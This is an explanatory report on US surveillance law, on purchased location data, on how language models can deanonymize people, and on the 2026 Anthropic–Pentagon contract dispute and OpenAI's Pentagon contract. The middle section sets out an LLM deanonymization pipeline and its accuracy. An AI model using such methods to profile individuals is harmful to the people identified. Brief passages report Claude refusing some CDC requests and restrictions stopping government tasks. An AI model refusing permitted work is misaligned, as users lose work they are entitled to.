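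The Supreme Court limited this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, in Carpenter v. United States in 2018. Investigators had used a court order to make phone companies hand over records of the cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. The Court held that acquiring seven days of these records was a search and generally required a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts described such data as "a detailed chronicle of a person's physical presence".

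In Chatrie v. United States, decided on 29 June 2026, the Court extended the rule to shorter periods. Police investigating a robbery in Virginia had made Google disclose which phones were near a credit union around the time of the crime. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* explains the Court's reasoning. Even a brief location record can reveal a trip to a psychiatrist or a political rally, and a rule that applied only after a certain number of hours would be unworkable, because nobody could say how to count two short periods with a gap between them.

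Both cases concerned records that the government forced a company to disclose. Agencies argue that buying data is different because the broker sells it willingly, and the wording of Chatrie leaves room for that argument. The police intruded on the phone user's privacy when they "demand[ed] the information" (quoted in Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chatrie v. United States*, 2026), whereas an agency that buys data from a broker does not demand it. No court has ruled on the question. Laperruque pointed out in March that the executive branch has never published its legal reasoning, although members of Congress have asked for it for years.

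Under the government's reading, an agency needs a warrant to get a week of someone's movements from a phone company but can buy much the same data from a broker without one. The best argument for this reading is that people can hardly expect privacy in something anyone can buy, and nobody thinks police need a warrant to buy a phone directory. But the Court based both decisions largely on how much the records reveal, which doesn't depend on who paid for them. In Chatrie, it also doubted that people who switch on location history have freely chosen to share it, and the same doubt applies to someone who taps "allow" in a prayer app. A court could rule either way. Until one does, officials can call the purchases lawful without any judge having agreed.

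Congress could settle the matter with a law. In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies, including the Pentagon, from buying certain sensitive data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate never took it up. Similar proposals, including the Government Surveillance Reform Act, were still pending in 2026. If they do not pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027, sponsors will have to reintroduce them. A lawyer at the Constitution Project told CyberScoop that Chatrie has not removed the need for such a law.

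### Foreign intelligence law and the Americans in the files

A separate body of law governs spying on foreigners. Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA), a special court reviews the government's applications, mostly in secret. The act defines "electronic surveillance" in four parts, each concerning the acquisition of information with "an electronic, mechanical, or other surveillance device". The definition therefore seems to exclude buying a file from a broker, which doesn't involve using such a device, and searching the file afterwards, which doesn't acquire anything new.

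Under the original FISA procedure, the government must show the court probable cause that each target is a foreign power or its agent. Section 702, which Congress added in 2008, dropped that requirement for foreigners abroad. The court approves general procedures for up to a year, and the agencies then choose their own targets and direct American communications companies to hand over the targets' messages. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), a summary by the anoni.net community, cites an official estimate of 349,823 targets in 2025.

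When a target writes to someone in Ohio, the NSA gets both sides of the conversation. Officials call this incidental collection, which means only that the American was not the target, not that the collection was accidental or small. The NSA has refused to estimate how many Americans' communications it holds. If each target had been in touch with just one American, and no two with the same one, the number for 2025 would be about 350,000.

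Congress let Section 702 lapse on 12 June 2026, but collection was still continuing at the end of the year because the lapse did not cancel existing approvals and the court had reportedly granted a one-year approval in March. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives its final date as 17 March 2027. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that if Congress does nothing, the government will then generally need an individual order for each target. One bill would restore the section unchanged. Another would require a warrant to search the data for information about Americans and would narrow the range of companies that have to cooperate, which Congress widened in 2024.

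Leading members of both parties want to restore Section 702 before the new Congress begins, possibly by attaching it to the annual defence bill. Negotiators had not settled this by 18 November. Wyden opposes a renewal without major reforms, and more than 25 civil society groups have asked Congress to require warrants and to stop agencies from buying data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain.

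Executive Order 12333, issued in 1981, governs much of the foreign intelligence work that FISA does not cover. It has no expiry date, and no court supervises what agencies do under it. Agencies may collect data in bulk, without starting from a particular target. Under a programme called SOMALGET, the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days, according to Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*. The recordings presumably included calls made by American tourists.

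Intelligence agencies rely on the same order when they buy data in bulk. According to Laperruque, the premise is that the government isn't deliberately acquiring Americans' records but assumes some will come with the rest. The order could become more important if Section 702 ends. In June, two Republican committee chairs urged the administration to draft a new executive order, if necessary, to make up for what the agencies would lose.

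The intelligence agencies also have their own rules for commercial data. A framework that ODNI issued in May 2024 calls for extra protection of "sensitive" data sets. A data set may qualify if it contains a "substantial" volume of Americans' identifying information, or more than a trivial amount of data about their activities that reveals a "pattern of life" over an extended period. Each agency decides whether its own purchases meet these tests. The framework does not list location data as sensitive, although the Supreme Court had explained six years earlier why it is.

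A policy memorandum has since replaced the 2024 document, according to *Intelligence-community rules for sensitive commercial data*, a tracking page on AI and government. The memorandum requires annual reports to Congress and public reports every two years. ODNI's September report still summarised the earlier framework, which suggests that much of it remains in place. The reporting requirement is useful, since it seems to have produced the first public figures. But an agency still doesn't need approval from anyone outside the executive branch to buy data on a million phones.

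### Whether searching is surveillance

Much of the disagreement between the government and its critics is about when surveillance happens. The government has long maintained that it happens when data is collected, and that searching lawfully held data for a particular American is a further use of the data, not a new act of surveillance. On this view, an agency could ask a model for everything a purchased database contains about one journalist without putting the journalist under surveillance.

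*Section 702*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, defends the legal side of this position by arguing that the government doesn't need a warrant to read what it already lawfully owns. For example, the FBI can get a tax fraud suspect's returns from the Internal Revenue Service without one. The special court has held four times that an FBI search of Section 702 data is not a separate event under the Fourth Amendment. The practical argument is that checking a name against existing files is one of the first things any investigator does, and a rule requiring probable cause at that stage would often demand the evidence that the check was meant to find.

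The tax example gives the government only limited support. In criminal cases that aren't about tax, a federal statute generally requires investigators to get a judge's order before they can see a person's return, even though the government already has it. Congress evidently thought that reading a file could need its own permission. It took a similar view of Section 702 data in 2024, when it wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures for searches into law. The courts aren't unanimous either. In United States v. Hasbajrami, a decision unsealed in January 2025, a federal district judge in Brooklyn found that warrantless searches of Section 702 data had violated the Fourth Amendment.

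Critics also point to the FBI's record when it had easy access. The special court found "persistent and widespread" violations of the search rules, including searches for people arrested at protests and checks on political donors. The bureau's own count of its searches for Americans has since fallen from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, before rising to 7,413 in 2025. Goitein (2026) warned in testimony on Section 702 that the true number may be much higher because the FBI failed to track all its searches. Even so, a fall of that size suggests that rules on searching can change what investigators do, which is a good reason to have them whatever the activity is called.

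"Collection" is also a problem, because officials have sometimes used it in almost the opposite way. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a guest post by anonymous readers who had studied the law, says that intelligence officials have used "gathering" for building a database and "collecting" for querying it. The post uses this distinction to explain how a Director of National Intelligence could deny under oath that the NSA collected any type of data on millions of Americans. If data is collected only when someone looks at it, and surveillance means only collecting, an agency can fill a database without conducting surveillance. If surveillance instead ends when the data arrives, the agency can also search the database without conducting surveillance. These arguments need not come from the same official, but a provider whose contract defines neither "collection" nor "surveillance" could face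 either one.

EFF, a digital rights group, objects to the wording about intention in OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon, which bars deliberate tracking through purchased data. Agencies often rely on "incidental" or purchased data to avoid stronger privacy rules, it argues, so a promise to avoid deliberate surveillance may exclude very little. For example, an agency that buys the prayer app's records to look for militants abroad has not deliberately tracked Americans, but an analyst who later searches those records for where one American user went on Fridays has done so by any ordinary standard.

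### What language models add

Intelligence agencies were combining data long before chatbots existed. Older tools searched several databases for the same phone number or name and joined the records that shared it. Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a Palantir tool called FALCON-SA to link government and commercial records in this way. The method works well on structured tables but badly on diaries, interview transcripts and arguments about films, where people reveal a lot about themselves without giving a phone number.

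Language models can use that kind of text to identify people. In one experiment in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent full internet access and only pseudonymous profiles from the technology forum Hacker News or conversations with participants in an Anthropic interview project. The agent identified people with high precision, doing work that the researchers estimate would take a dedicated human investigator hours.

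They then built a method for much larger collections. A model first extracts identifying clues from each person's writing, such as a profession, a home town or an unusual hobby. The software turns the clues into strings of numbers that place similar people close together, so it can quickly pick likely matches. A model then compares the best candidates and rejects those that don't fit. The researchers tested the method on three data sets with known answers. In the first, it had to link Hacker News accounts to LinkedIn profiles. In the second, it had to match the same people across different film forums on Reddit. For the third, the researchers split a single user's Reddit history into an earlier and a later half to see whether the method could rejoin them.

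At its best, the method found 68% of the true matches, and 90% of the matches it proposed were correct. The best method without a language model found almost none at that level of precision. For 1,000 people who each had a match, this would mean about 680 correct names and 76 wrong ones. That is impressive for software that starts from ordinary chatter, but 76 is a lot of wrong names if the next step is to visit the people identified.

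The experiment's results don't apply directly to the purchased data. The experiment used writing, whereas most of the documented purchases consist of location points, and an analyst can guess where a phone's owner lives from where the phone is at night, without a language model. People whose accounts researchers can verify may also be easier to find than people who are trying to hide. The closest match is the internet-traffic database, which includes browsing histories and occasionally the contents of messages. For location data, a model is more likely to be useful for combining sources. It could link a phone carried to a mosque, a clinic and a union office with a name from a property register and posts from a forum, then write a readable page about the person.

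The labour needed to profile people has probably protected more of them than the law has. If a human investigator needed three hours to build one such profile, profiling the 980,000 Americans in the prayer-app example would take 2.94 million hours, or nearly 1,500 years for one person working full time. No agency would attempt that, so whether it was allowed hardly came up. With a model, the work takes only computing time. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive centred his objection on this change, writing that AI can assemble "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a picture of anyone's life automatically and at massive scale.

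A model can also search for people who have a given trait. An analyst could ask which people in a data set are likely to attend a protest against immigration raids, or to organise an anti-abortion rally. Researchers have found that models can infer political views from text that never states them. These inferences may be wrong, and models tend to overestimate the chance that their answers are correct. One study of five models, which Just Security cites, found that they did so by between 20% and 60%. Officials will not always correct for this overconfidence if they fear blame for ignoring a warning more than for acting on a false one.

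### The case for allowing the analysis

Counterintelligence officers often have to start without a name. Suppose the FBI knows that a Russian intelligence officer met somebody in a Virginia car park on three evenings, but doesn't know who it was. Purchased location data could show which phones were there each time. The search would cover the records of several hundred shoppers and might leave two or three phones worth a closer look. Investigators couldn't have got an ordinary warrant for the person's phone records because they didn't yet know who the person was. A rule that barred models from using any bulk data about Americans would prevent this search.

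Armed forces have a defensive reason to examine the same data. Brokers sell to many customers, so a foreign intelligence service may be able to buy location data on soldiers who take their phones onto a base. Commanders must examine the data to learn what it reveals, and most of the people in it will be Americans. Barring the Pentagon from doing so would not make anyone safer if every other interested party could still look at the data.

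There is less official evidence for the value of purchased data than this reasoning suggests. Patel gave no example of the valuable intelligence. The Spokesman-Review notes that government task forces have warned for decades that US intelligence would fall behind without "open-source" data about adversaries, but much of that data isn't about Americans. Officials have made a much fuller public case for Section 702. The government credits it with contributing to more than 60% of the President's Daily Brief, and the House Intelligence Committee (2023) quoted a senior Justice Department official who warned against giving it up while China was increasing its efforts to spy on Americans. But those claims concern messages to and from selected foreign targets, so they don't show that buying the movements of a million app users is equally useful.

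Searching a large population for a rare type of person also produces many false alarms. Suppose 100 of the 980,000 Americans in the prayer-app example were foreign agents, and a model classified 99% of each group correctly. It would flag 99 agents and about 9,800 innocent people. The car-park search does far better because it begins with a known event and uses the data to narrow down who was there. A search for people who resemble agents has no such starting point, so providers could reasonably treat the two searches differently.

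The Chatrie case offers a model for supervising the narrower kind. The police had no suspect, but they had a three-step warrant. Google first supplied anonymised locations for phones within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. Police could then follow some of those phones over two hours and a wider area, and finally ask for the names of a few owners. The Supreme Court did not decide whether the warrant was valid, and one federal appeals court considers all such warrants unconstitutional. Two justices objected that the police, not a judge, had decided whom to follow in the later steps. An agency could meet that objection by going back to the judge each time. This would take longer than buying the data, but would seldom be too slow for investigating a meeting that has already happened.

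### What minimisation rules prevent

Agencies that acquire Americans' communications through foreign intelligence programmes have to follow minimisation rules, which limit what they may do with the data. They generally have to delete unreviewed information about Americans after five years. In reports, they replace an American's name with a label such as "USP1", and a reader who wants the name has to ask for it and give a reason. For Section 702 data, they also have to record the terms that analysts use to search for Americans. Agencies can still acquire the data and search it for an approved purpose. But the rules make casual snooping riskier, since an analyst who looks up a former girlfriend leaves a record, and they let a report on a foreign minister circulate without naming every American the minister met.

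Just Security argues that language models weaken each of these protections. Agencies may keep data for longer if a senior official certifies that it has intelligence value. A model could write thousands of plausible justifications in an afternoon, and an official who has to sign that many will read few of them. Hiding a name offers little protection when software can recognise people from context. If a report describes USP1 as a Boston shipping lawyer who spoke at a conference in Oslo in May, a model may supply the name even though no one has asked to see it.

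The rules on searching apply when an analyst types in something that identifies an American, such as an email address. Models can search by meaning, so they can find an American without such a term. If an analyst asks who is organising a protest, a model might return messages from an American woman who wrote only about "bringing everyone to the square on Saturday". The system wouldn't count this as a search for an American, because nobody entered her name. An agency could close part of this gap by logging every record that a model opens as well as the words that analysts type. The log would show that the model had opened her messages, although someone would still have to check it.

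The protections vary with the source of the data. Searches of Section 702 data must follow court-approved procedures. The executive branch writes and supervises the rules for data from Executive Order 12333 programmes, and the FBI need only have a "valid purpose" and obey the law. For purchased data, the 2024 framework listed sensible precautions, including limits on access, written justifications and the removal of information about Americans, but let agencies choose which to apply. An intelligence agency that bought the prayer app's records could therefore decide whether to delete the information about Americans.

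## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

No court or statute clearly stops the Pentagon from running a language model over purchased records of Americans, so a provider that objects has to put the restriction in its contract. Anthropic tried to do this in the winter of 2025–26. The Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, wanted a contract allowing every lawful use. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, and by March the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never before given an American company.

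### From a $200 million agreement to "any lawful use"

In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out the history, most of it undisputed, in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Pentagon was already using a government version of Claude through other companies' platforms, under a usage policy much looser than the public one. That policy permitted foreign intelligence analysis, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare".

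Anthropic had no technical way to enforce either limit. It couldn't see the Pentagon's prompts or the risk score that the government version of Claude recorded for each one. The Pentagon raised no security objection to the limits at the time. One of its agencies vetted Anthropic for 18 months and then gave it a top secret facility clearance.

The dispute began in autumn 2025, when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon platform that offers staff several companies' models. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry in an AI strategy memo, which required "any lawful use" language in every department contract for AI services.

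The Pentagon has to obey the law whatever its contracts say, so the phrase adds no restriction. It removes the supplier's right to refuse any lawful use. It also leaves the government to decide, at least at first, what is lawful, as it has done for purchased data.

### Two limits with different reasons

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's position in a statement on 26 February. The armed forces were already using Claude for intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations, and Amodei wanted that to continue. He supported lawful foreign intelligence and counterintelligence work, and called partly autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, vital to the defence of democracy. The only uses he refused were mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

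His objection to surveillance rested mainly on democratic values. A more accurate model wouldn't resolve it, since better profiles of innocent people would be more intrusive. His objection to autonomous weapons was mostly that today's models are too unreliable. He accepted that such weapons might one day be critical to national defence, and said he had offered to work with the Pentagon on making them reliable but it had not accepted. Anthropic could presumably drop its limit on autonomous weapons after enough good test results, but the limit on surveillance would have to stay at least until the law changed.

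In private the reasons overlapped a little. Amodei also warned the Pentagon that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended, which is a worry about reliability. But the difference between the reasons matters when deciding whose judgement should count. A model's maker probably knows a lot about how it fails, though the Pentagon runs its own tests. The maker has no special expertise in how much surveillance a democracy should accept. On that question, Anthropic could claim only the right of any seller not to take part.

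Neither limit would have prevented the use of Claude for targeting. The contract would have allowed Claude to help with every step of Karim's case, because the limit on surveillance protected only Americans.

### What the emails show

Amodei negotiated mostly with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Their emails ran from 4 December to 4 March and became public on 30 June, in one of Anthropic's lawsuits. *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic* (Dellinger, 2026) quotes several of them. In January, after weeks of silence, Michael wrote that he hoped to hear a revised position. Amodei repeated both limits. In an email on 15 January, he explained that they came from what Anthropic knew about how its models behave and fail, and that the company wasn't second-guessing how the department runs its operations.

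Michael replied that the proposal was "just not workable", and offered one more chance to agree on principles that could then become legal language. He told Amodei that the Pentagon recognises no distinction between defensive and offensive weapons, which suggests that Amodei had tried to draw one. Michael was probably right that this distinction would fail as a contract term, because the same drone can protect a convoy or attack one.

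Anthropic seems to have offered another compromise, though the account of it comes from Michael. He said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders proposed that the Pentagon could call them in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but Michael took it as a demand for "an approval role in the operational decision chain". An officer in the middle of an operation would understandably not want to call Anthropic to ask for an exception.

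By mid-February, Anthropic and the Pentagon were exchanging contract language. *Anthropic negotiates with the Pentagon*, published by Internal Tech Emails, reproduces a 15 February email in which Amodei wrote that some of Anthropic's intent may have "gotten lost in the back and forth". He also explained that "all lawful uses" was unacceptable because American law allows some domestic surveillance.

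The dispute then narrowed to one phrase about data. In an internal memo that leaked in early March, Amodei wrote that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic to delete a phrase about the "analysis of bulk acquired data". Roborhythms' *Amodei’s Leaked Memo Was Right and the Apology Was the Mistake*, a blog post that takes his side, reports that he found the request "very suspicious" because the phrase described exactly the use that worried the company most. Amodei wrote the memo in anger just after the talks collapsed and later apologised for it, but this detail is consistent with press reports that the sides fell out over commercial data on Americans.

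The Pentagon's public statements help explain why the phrase "analysis of bulk acquired data" mattered so much. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, wrote on 26 February that the military had no interest in conducting mass surveillance of Americans "(which is illegal)", in a post reproduced by Finviz, a financial news site. If mass surveillance is illegal by definition, a ban on it would not limit "all lawful uses" and would not cover data purchases that the government considers lawful. The two sides could then have signed the same ban and meant different things by it. "Analysis of bulk acquired data" names an activity, so a restriction on it would have applied regardless of what anyone called the activity or whether it was legal.

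Anandaday Misshra, a lawyer who specialises in AI regulation, also saw bulk data as the core of the dispute. In an article that longform.social reposted, he wrote that Anthropic could reasonably regard a model's processing of such data as domestic surveillance in practice. But the Pentagon may have had a legitimate reason to want the phrase removed. Unless the clause applied only to Americans, it would have covered the bulk analysis of foreign communications, which Anthropic did not want to stop.

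Late in February Amodei complained that the Pentagon's latest wording seemed to "completely remove our redlines". Dellinger reports that Hegseth announced the designation the next day. Yet on the morning of 4 March, after Hegseth had formally signed it, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here". By then the two sides may have disagreed over only a sentence or two. Dellinger adds that Michael owned stock in xAI, a competitor of Anthropic. That is a conflict of interest, but the emails Dellinger quotes don't show that it affected the talks.

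### The Pentagon's case

Officials, including Parnell, said they had no interest in the two uses Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and weapons that operate without human involvement. The Pentagon's objection was therefore to a company having the power to forbid those uses.

The Pentagon's main argument was about democracy. Voters choose the president, who appoints the defense secretary, and Congress and the courts can hold both to the law, but nobody elects the board of an AI company. If one supplier is allowed to write its views on surveillance into a military contract, another could do the same with its views on a particular war. Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that military authority belongs to the commander-in-chief and the department, "not a tech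 company", as quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

Officials also feared that the software might fail soldiers who depended on it. In a memo of 2 March, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation if the company thought one of its limits had been crossed. He cited the Anthropic executive's question about Claude's role in the Maduro raid. Government lawyers also pointed to a 2025 incident in which Claude refused some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

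The America First Policy Institute argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a vendor that can withhold a critical technology or attach conditions to it creates an operational risk, even if the vendor, in this case Anthropic, never intends sabotage. The institute, which is close to the administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeals court. Vague terms make the risk worse. For example, an officer might want to search phone records from a foreign port where 5,000 American sailors are on leave. If the officer has to ask a lawyer whether that is "mass surveillance of Americans", the ship under observation might leave before the lawyer replies.

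### Anthropic's replies

Amodei agreed with much of the argument about democracy. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it was free to choose suppliers who shared its views. He offered several times to help it move to another supplier. A company's refusal to sell something isn't a veto if the customer can buy it elsewhere, but in early 2026 the Pentagon had few alternatives. Michael later called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model". That reliance would have given a refusal by Anthropic more force than one by an ordinary supplier.

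On the danger to soldiers, Anthropic replied that it cannot access, change or switch off a version of Claude once the Pentagon has installed it. Any new version has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test it first. The health agency had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Amodei had also told the Pentagon that he did not object to Claude being used in the operation the executive had asked about.

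These facts largely answer Michael's fear of a remote shutdown, but they also show how weak the limits were. If Anthropic could neither see nor stop a forbidden use, it depended on the Pentagon to keep its word and would probably have learned of a breach only from a whistleblower or a newspaper.

Parnell's assurance didn't settle the matter either, because a spokesman's post doesn't bind the current secretary or the next one. Seventeen former national security officials, including former director of national intelligence Avril Haines, argued in a court brief supporting Anthropic that the Pentagon had never explained why it should have a capability for mass domestic surveillance or how it could use one lawfully. Vincent (2026) describes the group as bipartisan in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision*.

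Lawyers not involved in the case wrote more about the government's methods than about the limits. One, writing in Notice & Comment's *D.C. Circuit Review*, noted that the government chose not to wind down the relationship through ordinary channels. The Pentagon could have let the agreement lapse and bought another model, which would have respected both its authority over military policy and Anthropic's right to refuse.

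### The ultimatum and the designation

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other vendors had never raised them. Then he gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence, to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to label Anthropic a danger to the country while also treating its product as essential.

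Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and some other agencies six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. Read literally, this would have barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to their military contracts, such as general accounting.

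The formal designation followed in early March and was narrower. It barred Anthropic from Pentagon systems as a contractor or subcontractor. Hegseth issued it under Section 3252 of the military code, a 2010 law on national security systems, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which covers information technology across the government. In a four-page memo giving the reasons, Michael wrote that the risk had grown when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and again when the company became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

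Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Congress gave the appeals court in Washington sole power to review decisions under the 2018 act.

### Judge Lin's rulings

On 26 March, Lin, a judge in San Francisco, blocked Trump's order, Hegseth's announcement and the section 3252 designation. Her injunction didn't require the Pentagon to use Claude or prevent it from changing suppliers. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

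She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public, which violates the First Amendment, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that section 3252, which concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, did not fit the facts, because the government had no evidence that Anthropic planned to do either. The government's own behaviour suggested that it didn't believe Anthropic posed that risk. Michael was still trading drafts after the designation. In April, according to press reports that Lin cites, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began using Anthropic's new Mythos model.

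The ruling protects a provider's freedom to argue for usage limits, even during a negotiation, but doesn't give it a right to have them accepted. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". The Pentagon could have complied fully with the ruling and still bought only from companies that accept "any lawful use". The judgment did not depend on whether either use that Anthropic refused was lawful, or on where ordinary analysis becomes mass surveillance.

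### The D.C. Circuit's decision

The appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused in April to suspend the designation under the 2018 act. It weighed a "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The immediate result was that Anthropic could work for other agencies, but contractors could not use Claude on defence contracts.

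On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The 2018 act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. It doesn't mention adversaries, and the majority held that it requires no bad motive. Katsas wrote that the test "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). He had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower section 3252 definition.

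The courts differ more sharply on free speech. The majority held that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for its views on regulating AI. Lin had found that the refusal alone would not have led to the measures before her. She noted that government lawyers said the Pentagon feared secret changes to the model whatever its contractual rights, so accepting the term would not have removed the risk. She was judging a wider set of actions, including the two social media posts, but it's hard to see how both explanations of that week's events can be right.

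Lin and Katsas also saw the technology differently. Lin stressed that Anthropic cannot alter a model once it is installed. Katsas replied in effect that the Pentagon will always need the next model, because it cannot use AI systems that stay "trapped in amber", and that Anthropic shapes each new version through training. He added that such restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. His concern is reasonable, since testers will discover a refusal only if they think to try that request. But it applies to every provider, because they all train their models. Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. That description applies equally to the models that replaced Claude.

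This decision matters more to other providers than Lin's does. It allows the Pentagon to treat a supplier's openly stated limits, together with its control over training, as a risk to national security. It does not make such limits unlawful or require any supplier to sell without them. The majority did not need to decide whether Anthropic's terms had covered the overseas operation in dispute, because the department's uncertainty about whether Claude would perform was enough.

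Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She read the act as aimed at deception and subversion, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that any company replacing Anthropic would also have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) criticised the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress had described the threats it had in mind. Contractors had to act before the outcome was known, and lawyers at the firm Blank Rome suggested in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means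 For Gov't Contractors* that they assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products altogether.

The court had not ruled on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are limited evidence, however, and appeals courts seldom grant such requests. The government's appeal against Lin's injunction is before a different appeals court, which had paused it pending the Washington ruling.

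### The removal of Claude

In early March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by about the start of September. On 10 September, Michael said that around 90% of the classified work had moved to other models and the rest would follow by the end of the month. The Maven Smart System had switched months earlier. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, Vincent (2026) also reports Michael's claims that Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. Michael had obvious reasons to present the change as a success.

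The Pentagon now uses several companies' models, so no single supplier can delay its work as Anthropic might have. Anthropic's two limits stopped applying when the Pentagon stopped using the company's models, and the terms that OpenAI and the other replacements agreed to now apply to classified work.

### What Congress could change

Congress could impose either limit on the Pentagon directly, whichever model the Pentagon uses. The defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2027 is an obvious place to do so. The House proposal for guidelines on AI that recommends engagements would stop well short of a ban on fully autonomous weapons. A Senate committee has approved its own rules on AI and autonomous weapons. The bills on purchased data would restrict what agencies may buy without a warrant. They would address Amodei's example of purchased movement and browsing records, but not necessarily the use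 of a model to analyse data that an agency already holds.

By changing what is lawful, a ban passed by Congress would also narrow every contract that permits "any lawful use", including those of companies that never asked for a limit. Anthropic could not achieve this by negotiating.

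## OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon

OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out. The agreement put OpenAI's models on classified networks, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it prohibited the two uses that Anthropic had refused. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which OpenAI posted the next day, quotes several clauses and names a third prohibited use, high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" systems.

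Many users and employees thought the wording on surveillance was weak. Altman went back to Emil Michael, who had negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, and on 2 March OpenAI announced two more sentences for the contract. Axios' *Scoop* reports that nobody had formally signed them at that point. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) quotes an OpenAI spokesperson as saying in September that the signed agreement contains all three prohibitions.

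OpenAI does not appear to have announced any further amendment by early December. But it has never published the whole contract, and a definition or exception in the unpublished parts could change what the published clauses mean. Alan Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, argues in The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* that only releasing the contract would clear this up.

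### The February clauses on surveillance

The published text first allows the Pentagon to use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. The clauses that follow set limits, mostly by citing laws the Pentagon must already obey.

For intelligence work, the contract requires any handling of "private information" to comply with the Fourth Amendment, FISA, Executive Order 12333 and Pentagon directives that require a defined foreign intelligence purpose. The clause also forbids "unconstrained monitoring" of US persons' private information "as consistent with these authorities". It plainly rules out an illegal wiretap, and it also rules out monitoring that follows no rules. EFF asked who decides what "unconstrained" means. Almost any procedure is a constraint, so if analysts had to type a reason before each search, the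 Pentagon could call its monitoring constrained even if it searched the records of a million people.

The term "private information" left another gap. As Axios pointed out, the February text did not mention data from brokers, so the Pentagon could have used purchased location, browsing and financial records. Current law doesn't prohibit this, as Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Fortune (2026). A court reading only the February text would probably have allowed it too, because the clause forbids little that isn't already illegal.

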